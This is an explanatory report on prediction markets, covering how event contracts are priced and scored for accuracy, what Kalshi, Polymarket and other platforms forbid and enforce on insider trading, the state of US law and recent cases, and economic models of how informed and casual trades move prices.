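# Insider trading, casual bettors and the accuracy of prediction markets

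## What a prediction-market price is and how its accuracy is measured

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates by December or who will win a basketball game. An event contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price can serve as a forecast. If the contract sells for 30 cents, traders are putting the chance at roughly 30%. The University of Iowa opened the first modern electronic version in 1988 for teaching and research. Two companies dominate today, according to *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026). Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket settles its trades on a blockchain and runs its main exchange offshore. Lux and Sapozhnikov put industry trading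 volume at nearly $64 billion for 2025, most of it on sports.

Journalists, investors and officials increasingly quote prediction-market prices as probabilities. How accurate those probabilities are depends partly on who is trading. Some traders know the outcome in advance because of their job, some are better analysts, and many are casual bettors acting on a hunch.

### One contract from listing to payout

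Kalshi illustrates the life of a contract with a market on whether the US government would forgive student debt. Staff or customers can propose a market. The exchange writes rules that name the source that will decide the outcome and the latest time trading can end, which in this example was 10:00 am on December 31, 2024. It then lists the market and opens it for trading. US exchanges can certify for themselves that a new contract complies with the law, without waiting for the CFTC's approval. Gerlacher and Cohen (2026), in *Prediction markets*, count about 1,600 event contracts certified in 2025, up from an earlier average of about five a year.

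A new market has no price until traders set one. Suppose one trader offers 60 cents for a YES contract on debt forgiveness, and another offers 40 cents for a NO contract, which pays $1 if the event does not happen. According to Polymarket, the exchange matches these offers because they add up to $1, uses the dollar to create one YES and one NO contract, and gives each buyer the one they paid for. The market's first price is then 60 cents.

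That dollar stays locked up until the payout, which is what "full collateral" means, so nobody can lose more than they put in. The buyer at 60 cents can lose 60 cents or gain 40, and the person on the other side can lose 40 or gain 60. Kalshi explains that on its exchange a clearing house also stands between the two, so each has a claim on the clearing house and doesn't have to rely on the other to pay. But the CFTC has approved at least one platform to offer contracts on margin, where a trader posts only part of the possible loss, according to the law firm Katten's *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026).

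The locked dollar also ties the YES and NO prices together. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) explains that one YES plus one NO always redeems for $1. If the pair sold for 95 cents, traders could buy it for a certain 5-cent profit, and their buying would soon push the prices back up. Buying YES at 60 cents is therefore the same bet as selling NO at 40 cents, so the exchange can treat YES and NO as a single market.

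Most trades after the first go through the order book, the list of offers waiting for someone to accept them. In an example from Kalshi's *The Orderbook*, the best offer to buy YES (the bid) is 71 cents and the best offer to sell YES (the ask) is 74 cents. The bid for NO is therefore 26 cents and the ask is 29 cents, because an offer to sell YES at 74 is the same as an offer to buy NO at 26.

A maker posts an offer and waits, and a taker accepts a waiting offer. The three-cent gap between bid and ask is the spread, which the taker pays for not waiting. A taker who bought both sides of this book would spend 74 + 29 cents, or $1.03, for a guaranteed dollar. If takers accepted a maker's bids at 71 and 26 cents, the maker would spend 97 cents for the same dollar.

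The "price" of a prediction-market contract is somewhat ambiguous. Polymarket displays the midpoint of the bid and the ask, so with a bid of 34 cents and an ask of 40, the site shows 37%, although someone who wants to buy right away pays 40 cents. If the spread is wider than ten cents, the site shows the last trade price instead. The difference hardly matters in a busy market, but in a thinly traded one, researchers who score midpoints may be scoring noticeably different forecasts from those who score last trades.

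Traders can sell at any time before the market closes. In Kalshi's example, if the government had forgiven the loans on September 14, 2023, trading would have stopped at 10:00 the next morning, and the exchange would have declared the result five hours later from the source named in the rules. Each winning contract then pays $1, usually within about three hours. Polymarket leaves the decision to a separate process in which people can challenge a proposed result. That process takes at least two hours and can take days or weeks if there is a dispute, according to DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

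Kalshi notes that a market can stay open after the event appears to have happened, while the exchange waits for an official source. During those hours the price sits near $0 or $1 because people already know the outcome. Including these prices when measuring accuracy makes the market's forecasts look better than they were.

### Who is on the other side

A casual bettor, whom economists call a noise trader, has an opinion but no information that the price lacks. Casual bettors may know a lot, as lifelong fans of a team usually do, but if the price already reflects what they know, their trades add no information to it. According to Gerlacher and Cohen, ordinary retail customers, many but not all of whom are casual bettors, make up the vast majority of users but a minority of the volume.

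A market maker is a firm or person that posts offers to buy and sell all day and tries to profit from the spread. Gerlacher and Cohen use basketball to illustrate a large risk of the job. Suppose a maker is offering to sell a contract that pays if the Lakers lose, and news breaks that a star player is injured. Whoever sees the news first buys at the old price. If that price was 40 cents and the injury raised the chance that the Lakers lose to 55%, the maker loses an average of 15 cents per contract. Economists call this problem adverse selection, because the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those who know it is bad for the maker. A bookmaker can restrict customers who win too much, but a market maker on an exchange cannot choose who accepts his offers.

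Hedgers trade for insurance. A company that fears higher taxes under a Democratic Congress might buy contracts on a Democratic win and accept paying a little more than they are worth, as people do with fire insurance. Such trades can move a price away from the best estimate of the chance even when no one is mistaken about that chance, which is one reason to be careful about calling the price a "probability".

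Some traders know more than the price reflects. An insider holds non-public information about the outcome because of a job, a duty or a personal connection. A skilled trader has a record over many markets that is too good to be luck. "Informed trader" covers both, along with anyone else whose trades carry real information. The term is deliberately broad because speculators profit from "superior information or judgment", as Lux and Sapozhnikov put it, and it is often impossible to tell which from the trades alone. Whether the buyer who took the maker's 40-cent offer was the team's physiotherapist or a fan at courtside who saw the player limp, the record would show a purchase at 40 cents shortly before the news.

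Two cases in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) show the difference between suspicious trades and evidence of insider trading. In the hours before Iran's strike on Israel in October 2024, the holders of six newly created crypto wallets bought YES at prices as low as ten cents and made about $1.2 million. The timing and the new wallets are suspicious, but a blind guess at ten cents pays off one time in ten if the price is right. Out of a thousand people making such guesses, about a hundred will win by luck, and someone who searches only among the winners will find them. In the other case, federal prosecutors charged a US Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, in April 2026 with using classified information about an American operation in Venezuela to make roughly $410,000 over thirteen Polymarket trades. His case differs from that of the wallets because of his job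 and the information it allegedly gave him, neither of which appears in the trading record.

An insider who uses an old account and keeps the stakes moderate can also look like a good analyst. The law doesn't clearly separate the two either, because rules written for company shares apply only awkwardly to trading on decentralized markets, as *ForesightFlow* (2026) points out.

### Accuracy, calibration and efficiency

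People use "accurate" loosely for at least three properties of a price, and a market can have one without the others.

Accuracy in the strict sense is how close a forecast comes to what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who proposed it for rain forecasts. It is the average, over all the forecasts, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A lower score is better. Here is the score for five invented contracts.

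| Contract | Price | Outcome | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| D | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| E | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The squares add up to 0.51, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.102. Contract C accounts for most of that score. Someone who priced every contract at 50 cents would score 0.25 whatever happened, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for forecasts made with no information.

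The score rewards honesty about doubt, and counting correct calls does not. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, give the example of an event with a true chance of 60%. Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both are backing the same side, so both are right 60% of the time. Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24, however, and Bob's is 0.40. In general, if the true chance is p and the price is q, the expected score is

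p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The part p(1 − p) is luck that no forecaster can remove, and (q − p)² is the penalty for a wrong price. For Bob, the two parts are 0.24 and 0.16.

Prices are calibrated when they match frequencies, so that 30% of all contracts priced at 30 cents pay out. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) starts from a looser condition, that the forecasts over some set of events should add up to the number of events that occur, and treats the equal-price version as the special case that matters most in practice. Calibration lets people act on a price at face value, but a market can easily be calibrated without being informative. If 30 of 100 contracts will pay and a market prices all 100 at 30 cents, it is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which 30 will pay. A second market that prices 40 of the same contracts at 60 cents,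 of which 24 pay, and the other 60 at 10 cents, of which 6 pay, is also perfectly calibrated and much more useful. The Brier score distinguishes the two, at 0.21 for the first market and 0.15 for the second.

Statisticians call the missing quality sharpness, meaning how far the forecasts commit themselves, and Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that a forecaster should aim for as much of it as calibration allows. The point is an old one. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. In his own table of ten forecasts it rained three times. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. (Brier added up the errors for rain and for no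 rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. Halve his numbers to compare them with modern ones.)

A market is efficient if no trade based on available information makes a profit on average, after costs. Kalshi's *Working with Event Contracts* gives the usual argument for efficiency. If a contract with a 40% chance of paying out sold for less than 40 cents, people could buy it and expect to gain, and their buying would raise the price. This requires somebody who notices the gap, has cash to tie up until the payout, and finds the gap larger than the cost of trading. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) gives Kalshi's fee for takers as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. If that contract is worth 51 cents, a taker who buys it loses three quarters of a cent on average, so the error can persist.

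A market can have a good Brier score and still misprice contracts enough for traders to profit. Suppose 1,000 contracts sell at 5 cents each and 20 of them pay, although the price implied 50. By the formula above, the mispricing adds only 0.03², or 0.0009, to the Brier score. The buyers have spent $50 to collect $20. Anyone who took the other side by buying 1,000 NO contracts at 95 cents has spent $950 and collects $980, less about $3.30 in fees.

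Calibration can hide the same thing. Let 100 contracts trade at 50 cents and let 50 pay, which looks flawless. If 30 of the 50 home teams among them won and only 20 of the 50 away teams, a bettor who knew of that pattern beforehand could have backed the home teams and bet against the away teams, and turned $50 into $60 before fees. (The "beforehand" matters. Almost any set of past results contains a pattern that would have made money.)

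Efficiency is also relative to a body of information. A price can be efficient with respect to all public information while an insider makes a large profit. The insider's profit therefore does not by itself show that the price was a poor forecast given what the public knew.

Accuracy scores depend partly on how predictable the events are. A fairly priced coin toss scores 0.25 and a fairly priced 2-cent longshot scores about 0.02, though neither price could be improved. A platform that lists many near-certainties will therefore look more accurate than one that lists close games. Timing also matters because, as Yang and colleagues note, an event that is very uncertain a week ahead may be almost settled hours before the end. A fair comparison of two markets uses similar events at similar times before the outcome, or measures both markets against a common baseline.

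### Three questions for the evidence

Whether insiders and casual bettors make these markets better or worse is too broad a question to test, but it can be split into narrower ones that data can address.

Casual bettors make prices less accurate if they push them away from the best estimate of an event's chance given what people knew at the time. Nobody observes that estimate directly, so researchers infer it from how often many similar contracts pay out. Casual bettors can lose money steadily without making the forecast less accurate, if other traders absorb their orders before the price moves.

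The public learns from an insider's purchase only if it moves the price, and the insider has every reason to move it as little as possible. Market makers who fear insiders may also post worse offers to everyone.

The hardest question to answer is whether a platform's rule on insiders changes either effect. Platforms with different rules also differ in their customers, their fees and the events they list, and any of these differences could produce a gap in accuracy regardless of the rule.

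## What Kalshi, Polymarket and other platforms forbid and enforce

By late 2026, both Kalshi and Polymarket forbade trading on misused confidential information. They differ in how much they know about their customers, how much one customer may stake, and which authority can pursue a customer who breaks the rule. Kalshi presents itself as the well-policed alternative to Polymarket, and Fortune (2026) described the rivalry in those terms when Kalshi announced its first insider-trading penalties. The written rules don't support that contrast, so researchers can't rely on it to treat one platform as a market without insiders and the other as a market with them.

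### The rules on paper

Polymarket runs two exchanges, and most research and most of the scandals concern the older, offshore one.

| | Kalshi | Polymarket, offshore | Polymarket US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | CFTC-designated exchange since 2020 | No CFTC designation; closed to US customers under a 2022 settlement | CFTC-designated exchange, acquired in 2025 |
| Identity checks | Before the first trade | A crypto wallet, with no name attached, in the cases up to early 2026 | Before the first trade |
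| Rule on non-public information | Bans insider trading and manipulation | Explicit ban since March 2026 | Explicit ban |
| Surveillance and penalties | In-house team; fines, suspensions, referrals to the authorities | Flags suspicious trades and refers them to the authorities | Legal duty to monitor trading and enforce its rules |
| Cap on one trader | Varies by contract, often $25,000 | No general cap | Varies under the exchange's rules |

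A CFTC designation is a licence to run an exchange, and it comes with duties. Hong (2026), in *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading*, reports that Kalshi sends all its trades to the CFTC every day and that customers must prove who they are before they can trade. These identity checks help Kalshi enforce its rules. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026) that his staff match customers' names against lists of salaried campaign workers, whom Kalshi bars from election markets. They also search social media and employment records for links between a suspicious bettor and the event. He said the name-matching had prevented hundreds of cases.

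Polymarket has two exchanges because of a dispute with the CFTC. In January 2022 the company paid a $1.4 million penalty for offering event contracts without registration and agreed to keep Americans out of markets that broke US rules. In July 2025 it bought a small licensed exchange, QCEX, for $112 million, and late that year the CFTC cleared the way for its return to the United States. In March 2026 Polymarket published integrity rules for both exchanges, which forbid trading on stolen confidential information or an illegal tip, and trading by anyone who could influence the outcome.

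Polymarket's offshore exchange identifies customers by their wallets, and the blockchain records every trade a wallet makes, so outsiders can read its whole history without knowing who owns it. Kalshi knows its customers' names, but its public trade feed does not show who traded. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, a study of suspected insiders by the law professors Mitts and Ofir, states that Polymarket has hosted most of the documented suspicious trading. That may well reflect how many insiders trade there, but it must also reflect how much easier it is for outsiders to document their trades.

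The two chief executives have talked about insiders rather differently. *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports that Kalshi's Tarek Mansour argued in October 2026 that transparent trading helps to expose insider dealing. Polymarket's Shayne Coplan said in a late 2025 interview that one attraction of his platform is that it gives people a financial reason to reveal what they know. He said this before the March 2026 rules, and a company can hold that view while banning theft of information. The economist Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, goes further. "You want them trading," he said of insiders in an interview that Hong quotes, because the purpose of the market is to inform decisions.

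### Small stakes at PredictIt and Iowa, gambling law at Betfair

PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets began under an older arrangement, in which CFTC staff promised by letter not to act against a university project that stayed small. Iowa received its letters in 1992 and 1993 and limits each account to $500. PredictIt, a project of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, received its letter in 2014, with limits of 5,000 traders per contract and $850 per trader. The staff withdrew that letter in 2022, and PredictIt's operator and some of its users challenged the withdrawal in court. In 2025 the CFTC raised the limit per trader to $3,500, dropped the limit on the number of traders and then designated a PredictIt affiliate as a full exchange.

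The conditions in these letters concerned the size and academic purpose of the markets more than the sources of traders' information. But a low cap on investment limits insiders' profits even if no one identifies them. A trader certain of an outcome priced at 10 cents could make at most $7,650 under PredictIt's old cap, and $4,500 with a full Iowa account. The cap limits good analysts just as much, and how that affects prices is a separate question.

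Betfair, the British betting exchange, operates under gambling law, and its licence from the Gambling Commission requires it to verify customers' identities and report suspicious betting. The size of a stake is limited more by what other customers offer than by any fixed cap. The relevant crime in Britain is cheating at gambling, under section 42 of the Gambling Act 2005. It covers bets of every kind, so prosecutors don't first have to establish what sort of financial instrument a bet is. In April 2025 the Commission charged 15 people with this offence over bets on the date of the 2024 general election. American prosecutors have no equivalent offence, which causes much of their difficulty.

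### What US law leaves legal

American insider-trading law developed around company shares. A corporate insider who trades on the company's secrets breaks a duty to its shareholders. An outsider can also be liable if he trades on confidential information in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted him with it. The Supreme Court accepted this theory, called misappropriation, in 1997. Both theories require a security. Mitts and Ofir argue that a contract on whether a president will fall from power is probably not a security, so the best-developed body of insider-trading law mostly does not apply to it.

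The CFTC's main anti-fraud provision, Rule 180.1, copies much of the language of the securities rule but is narrower in effect. It forbids deception in connection with a swap, a futures contract or a commodity sale. *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rule creates no general duty to disclose what one knows. A grain company that knows its own harvest has failed may buy wheat futures without telling anyone. Commodity markets could hardly work otherwise, because firms use them to hedge risks they learn about before others do. Trading on secret information generally breaks the rule only when the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of an existing duty to its source.

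That test is awkward to apply to George Santos, a former congressman. According to Fortune (2026), he boasted that he would attend President Trump's State of the Union address on February 24, 2026, and then bet on Kalshi that he wouldn't. Kalshi referred his trades to the Justice Department and the CFTC. Any secret he traded on concerned his own plans, so it is hard to see whose confidence he betrayed. The boast may matter more, because Rule 180.1 also covers misleading statements. Levin and colleagues call this kind of danger structural, because the trader can influence the event itself, and distinguish it from the ordinary misuse of confidential information.

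Prosecutors can also turn to wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property, but the inside information must count as property. In 2025 a federal appeals court decided the case of Nathaniel Chastain, who had bought digital collectibles before his employer featured them on its website. Mitts and Ofir write that, after this decision, the information must have had commercial value to the party it was taken from. Google's unpublished search rankings might meet that standard. Military plans are valuable to an army but perhaps not commercially, and a friend's wedding plans are even less likely to qualify. Mitts and Ofir mention a user who bought contracts on Taylor Swift's engagement in the days before she announced it. If a friend of the couple had made those trades, that friend could have broken a platform's rules without breaking any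 federal law.

Some trading on private knowledge is therefore legal, and exchanges that ban it are stricter than the law. Levin and colleagues note that platforms' bans appear to cover conduct that the CFTC and the Justice Department may be unable to pursue. In those cases only the exchange can punish the trader, and only if it can identify them.

In February 2026 the CFTC issued an advisory confirming its authority over fraud in prediction markets and told designated exchanges that they have an independent duty to keep audit trails, monitor trading and enforce their rules. The law firm King & Spalding notes that a separate CFTC regulation bars exchange staff from trading on or sharing what they learn through their official duties. That could matter because a platform's employees can see customers' bets.

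### Kalshi's penalties

The first penalties Kalshi made public, on February 25, 2026, involved small sums. Artem Kaptur, an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast, had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos. GBH (2026) reports that what Kalshi called his "near-perfect trading success" on bets with low odds drew the investigators' attention. Kalshi took back his profit of about $5,400, added a $15,000 penalty and suspended him for two years. A candidate for governor of California, who had bet about $200 on his own race, paid a little over $2,200 and was suspended for five years. Kalshi imposed these fines, although Mitts and Ofir attribute them to the CFTC, which described the cases in its advisory.

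Judging by Kaptur's penalty, a trader with the same profit at stake would make money on average unless Kalshi caught more than about one in four such traders (5,400 ÷ 20,400). The suspension and the risk to his job make the deterrent considerably stronger, which is probably why bans of this kind work best on people with careers to lose. Semafor suggested that his employer, Beast Industries, which owned the information, might have the strongest legal claim against him.

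By May 2026 Kalshi had suspended three congressional candidates for betting on their own races, according to ABC News. Hong reports that federal officials had looked into whether Gabriel Perez, a former White House teleprompter operator, used advance knowledge of the president's speeches to trade on which words they would contain. Kalshi said it would try to reimburse the traders Santos had harmed if it recovered money from him.

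These numbers are small beside the number of alerts. ABC News reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that figure in the first quarter of 2026 alone. DeNault told Semafor that his team clears the vast majority of flagged trades after reviewing them. The cleared trades may include insider trades that investigators could not prove, as well as innocent ones.

### The Maduro case

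The most important test of the law concerns the offshore Polymarket exchange. The Justice Department alleges that Gannon Van Dyke, the Army master sergeant arrested in April 2026, helped plan and carry out the operation he bet on, the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. He is charged with exploiting government secrets for profit, stealing those secrets, commodities fraud, wire fraud and making an illegal financial transaction. He has pleaded not guilty.

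According to Stars and Stripes (2026), prosecutors say he opened and funded the account around December 26, 2025, and placed his bets between December 27 and January 2. He bought YES on contracts that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January and that US forces would be in Venezuela by then. At trial, prosecutors said he turned $32,000 into more than $400,000, which implies an average price of about 7 cents per contract.

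His lawyers first argued that the statutes on illegal swap trades do not apply to bets on a prediction market. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, swaps include contracts that pay out on an event with potential economic consequences, and Congress gave the CFTC authority over swaps after the 2008 financial crisis. The first three charges rest on that Act, so the argument threatened most of the indictment. *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that prosecutors answered that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic". They said the contracts would count as swaps even under the test that a federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had applied. The CFTC also opposed dismissal, with the judge's permission, according to Law360's *CFTC Weighs In On Criminal Case Over Soldier's Maduro Bet*.

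The judge left the question for the trial (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A week earlier, Van Dyke's lawyer had also challenged the location, writing in a letter that prosecutors had no evidence tying the alleged crimes to Manhattan (ABC News, 2026, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*). That objection arises partly from the platform's design, since trades on an offshore exchange that settles on a blockchain have no obvious physical location.

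The jury heard opening statements on December 8, 2026. The prosecutor said that Van Dyke had breached the Army's trust to make money. His lawyer, Mark Garagos, replied that Van Dyke had used no nonpublic information, and that nobody had yet given the order to seize Maduro when Van Dyke placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026). The argument about the order could matter in other cases, because an officer who knows about a plan does not know that it will happen. But a bettor who pays 7 cents needs only a good reason to think that the chance is well above 7%, and knowledge of serious preparations might be such a reason.

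Polymarket flagged the bets and reported them to the government, according to the same account. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the company simply tolerates insiders. But Polymarket does not hold its customers' names, so it depends on investigators to identify them.

Federal authorities have brought at least one other large Polymarket case. In May 2026 prosecutors charged a Google employee, Michele Spagnuolo, with using inside information to make more than $1 million by betting on what people were searching for. The CFTC brought its own charges and put the profit at $1.2 million, according to Finance Magnates' *George Santos Probe Adds to Growing Insider-Trading Pressure on Prediction Markets*. Lawyers at the firm Akin expect the case to help settle how far US commodity law extends to foreign trading, according to their Law360 article *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider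 Trading Reach*.

### Suspicions without a case

In many other episodes the trades look odd but no insider has been identified. In the best-known case, six new wallets made about $1.2 million betting on an attack involving Iran. Mitts and Ofir place the trades in the hours before the US-Israeli strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, which matches the contract's title, "US strikes Iran by February 28?" (*Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* dates the episode to October 2024, apparently by mistake.) One of the wallets placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance of a strike, and made about $553,000.

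The evidence in the KPMG case is weaker. *KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket*, by a trader who writes as eventwaves, describes an account that bet small amounts on most companies' earnings and large amounts on Wells Fargo, CarMax and Five Below, all audited by KPMG. Auditors see results before the public does, but KPMG is one of four firms that audit most large American companies. If it audited a fifth of the companies with earnings contracts, three large bets picked at random would all land on its clients about 0.8% of the time, and a few of several hundred active accounts would show the pattern by chance. People looking for leaks could also have noticed a shared bank, law firm or printer, which makes a chance match more likely. An article republished by the crypto exchange MEXC says that nobody has clearly identified a KPMG insider. Checking whether the pattern continued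 in later earnings seasons would be a much better test than finding more examples in the seasons that suggested it.

Kalshi's inquiry in October 2026 into bets on the next White House press secretary poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Before the news broke that President Trump had chosen Katie Zacharia, someone bet $19 on her late on a Thursday, and bets of about $74 and $80 followed on Friday, according to The News International's *Probe launched into trades tied to Katie Zacharia selection* (2026). *Kalshi Investigates Three Bets That Stood to Turn $173 Into $9,600* (Tupikova, 2026) gives the prices as 1 and 2 cents. Some longshots at that price win by luck, so the timing alone proves little. But Kalshi, unlike anyone outside the company, has the bettors' names and can check whether any of them knows someone in the White House.

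Insider trading may be worse in entertainment contracts. The reality show *Survivor* airs months after filming, so many contestants and crew members already know the winner, and ABC News reports that Kalshi's bettors predicted the most recent one with remarkable accuracy. A ban covers the contestants and crew, but it is much harder to enforce against their relatives.

### Rules still in motion

In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market, said it was monitoring prediction markets for insider trading and fraud, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026). It was mainly interested in contracts about company earnings. Earlier that month the SEC had approved a rule change letting an exchange list yes-or-no options on companies' key performance indicators, as its chairman announced in *Statement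 on the Commission's Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (Atkins, 2026). Such an option, listed under the SEC's rules, is much closer to ordinary securities law than a similar Kalshi contract. So an auditor who bets on a client's results could face quite different law depending on where he places the bet.

The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), published on June 12, also proposes new rules. They concern the types of event contract that registered exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The rules could affect insiders indirectly by keeping some contracts off those exchanges, but they have no force until the Commission adopts a final version.

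Kalshi has a federal licence, but several states say its sports contracts are gambling and need a state licence too. On July 7, 2026 a federal judge refused to stop New York from enforcing its gambling laws against the company, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Rejects Kalshi Argument That CFTC Supersedes State Gambling Rules* (2026). The CFTC has sided with the exchanges and challenged several states' restrictions. If states shut out Kalshi's customers, the mix of people trading there will change for reasons unrelated to insiders, and a before-and-after comparison of its prices would also reflect that change.

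Representative Ritchie Torres has introduced a bill, H.R. 7004, that would bar federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on event contracts when they hold material non-public information. Mitts and Ofir doubt that it would have prevented the cases they studied, because existing statutes already cover soldiers and the bill would not apply to an Israeli reservist, an employee of OpenAI or a friend of Taylor Swift. They would rather extend the misappropriation theory, through CFTC rules, to everyone who owes a duty of confidentiality to an employer or government. They would also require any platform that serves Americans to register and monitor its trading, wherever it is based. They concede that registration would reach only operators who submit to it or whom the CFTC can pursue abroad.

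## How informed and uninformed trades move a price

A rule against insider trading can change a market's accuracy only by changing the orders that reach the exchange, so its effect depends on how orders move the price. Economists have two standard accounts of this, which differ on the role of casual bettors. In one, casual bettors lose money to better-informed traders, and those profits lead more people to gather information, which makes prices more accurate. In the other, every trader has limited money, so the price reflects traders' beliefs weighted by the money behind them, and a crowd of casual bettors pulls it toward the crowd's opinion.

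Both accounts are logically sound. They differ in what they assume about traders' budgets, and about whether traders learn anything from one another's orders.

### One insider and a crowd

The idea that losing bettors pay for information builds on a model in Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). The model has three kinds of trader. An insider knows what the contract is worth. Casual bettors buy and sell at random. Market makers see the net total of everyone's orders, but not who placed them, and set the price at their best estimate of the contract's value given that total. Competition leaves market makers with no profit on average, which may not hold in real markets. Kyle's "insider" is anyone with information that nobody else has, which includes a gifted analyst as well as an official with a secret.

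Before trading starts, everyone expects the contract to be worth p0. Its true value v differs from p0 by an amount with variance Σ0, so √Σ0 is the typical size of the surprise. The casual bettors' net order u averages zero and has a standard deviation of σu contracts. If the insider orders x contracts, the market makers set the price

p = p0 + λ(x + u)

where λ is the price impact, the amount by which each net contract bought raises the price.

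The insider knows that his own buying pushes up the price he pays. He pays p0 + λx per contract on average, so he expects a profit of (v − p0 − λx)x. A tiny order wastes his information, and an order big enough to push the price all the way to v earns nothing. The best order is halfway between:

x = (v − p0) / 2λ

The market makers have to guess how much of a large total is information and how much is chance. In the solution, where the insider's orders and the market makers' pricing are each the best reply to the other,

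λ = √Σ0 / (2σu)

(The theorem in the published article puts the 2 in the wrong place. Kyle's own derivation leads to this version, and so does a set of Stanford lecture notes, Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 3*.)

Suppose a contract trades at 50 cents, √Σ0 is 20 cents, and σu is 10,000 contracts. Then λ is one cent per thousand contracts. An insider who knows that the contract is worth 70 cents buys 10,000, expecting to pay 60 cents each and make $1,000. If casual bettors sell 10,000 contracts at the same time, the market makers see no net demand, and he buys at 50 cents. If casual bettors also buy 10,000, the price rises to 70 cents and he makes nothing.

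On average, the price removes half of the initial variance, leaving Σ0/2, so the typical error in this example falls from 20 cents to about 14. With a single insider, this result does not depend on σu. If casual betting doubles, an order of a given size moves the price half as far and the insider trades twice as much, so the forecast is as accurate as before. His average profit, ½σu√Σ0, doubles.

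That result is for a single round of trading. Over many rounds, Kyle's insider spreads out his orders, and his information enters the price at a steady rate until the price contains all of it at the end. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, show that several insiders who know the same thing trade aggressively and reveal most of it very quickly. If they know different things, they may hold back instead, each hoping the others will reveal something first, according to the survey in Vives (2009), *Price and information dynamics in financial markets*. Vives adds that an insider trades faster when his information is about to go stale. Whoever controlled the wallet that began buying 71 minutes before news of the Iran strike had little time to spread out orders.

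The model assumes that values follow a normal distribution, but event contracts end at either $0 or $1. In the example, v is best read as the chance of the event given what the insider knows. The normal approximation is then reasonable in the middle of the price range and poor near the ends. An insider who knows the outcome has a typical surprise of √(p(1 − p)), which is 50 cents when the price is 50 cents but only 22 cents when it is 5 cents. λ should therefore change as the price moves. *ForesightFlow* adapts λ to prices between 0 and 1 and to a market whose public record shows which side started each trade.

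A model by Glosten and Milgrom, also from 1985, treats the yes-or-no case directly. Traders arrive one at a time and trade one contract each. In Smith's example half of them know the outcome and the rest trade at random. Starting from 50 cents, the first purchase takes place at 75 and a second at 90, but a sale after the first purchase takes place at 50, because the two orders cancel. Vives draws out a consequence for contracts with two possible outcomes. Informed traders never ignore their own information to follow the herd, because the price already accounts for everything the earlier trades implied. (Herding can come back if market makers don't know how good other people's information is. In that case they may react too little to a run of orders.)

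### How noise can pay for information

Kyle's insider gets his information for nothing. Suppose instead that anyone can find out the contract's value by spending $300 on data, polling or a week's work. Dridi and Germain (2000), in *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly*, give the formulas for N informed traders who all know the value. Each expects to earn

σu√Σ0 / ((N + 1)√N)

and together they reveal a share N/(N + 1) of the original uncertainty. Each one trades less than a lone insider would, because he expects the others to be pushing the price the same way. Their combined orders are still larger relative to the random ones, so the market makers learn more from the total.

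People will keep buying the information as long as the next buyer can expect to make at least the $300 it costs. Here are the expected profits before that cost, with √Σ0 at 20 cents.

| Informed traders | Share of uncertainty revealed | Profit each, σu = 10,000 | Profit each, σu = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | $471 | $943 |
| 3 | 3/4 | $289 | $577 |
| 4 | 4/5 | $200 | $400 |
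| 5 | 5/6 | $149 | $298 |

When σu is 10,000, two people buy the information, because a third buyer would earn only $289, less than the information costs. The price then removes two thirds of the uncertainty. When casual betting doubles, four people buy the information, since a fifth buyer would fall $2 short of covering its cost, and the price removes four fifths of the uncertainty. The typical error drops from 11.5 cents to 8.9, and the average Brier penalty for a wrong price falls from 0.013 to 0.008. Trading also becomes easier, because an order for a thousand contracts moves the price by 0.4 cents instead of 0.94. Casual bettors as a group lose $1,600 instead of $943, and these losses pay for the better forecast.

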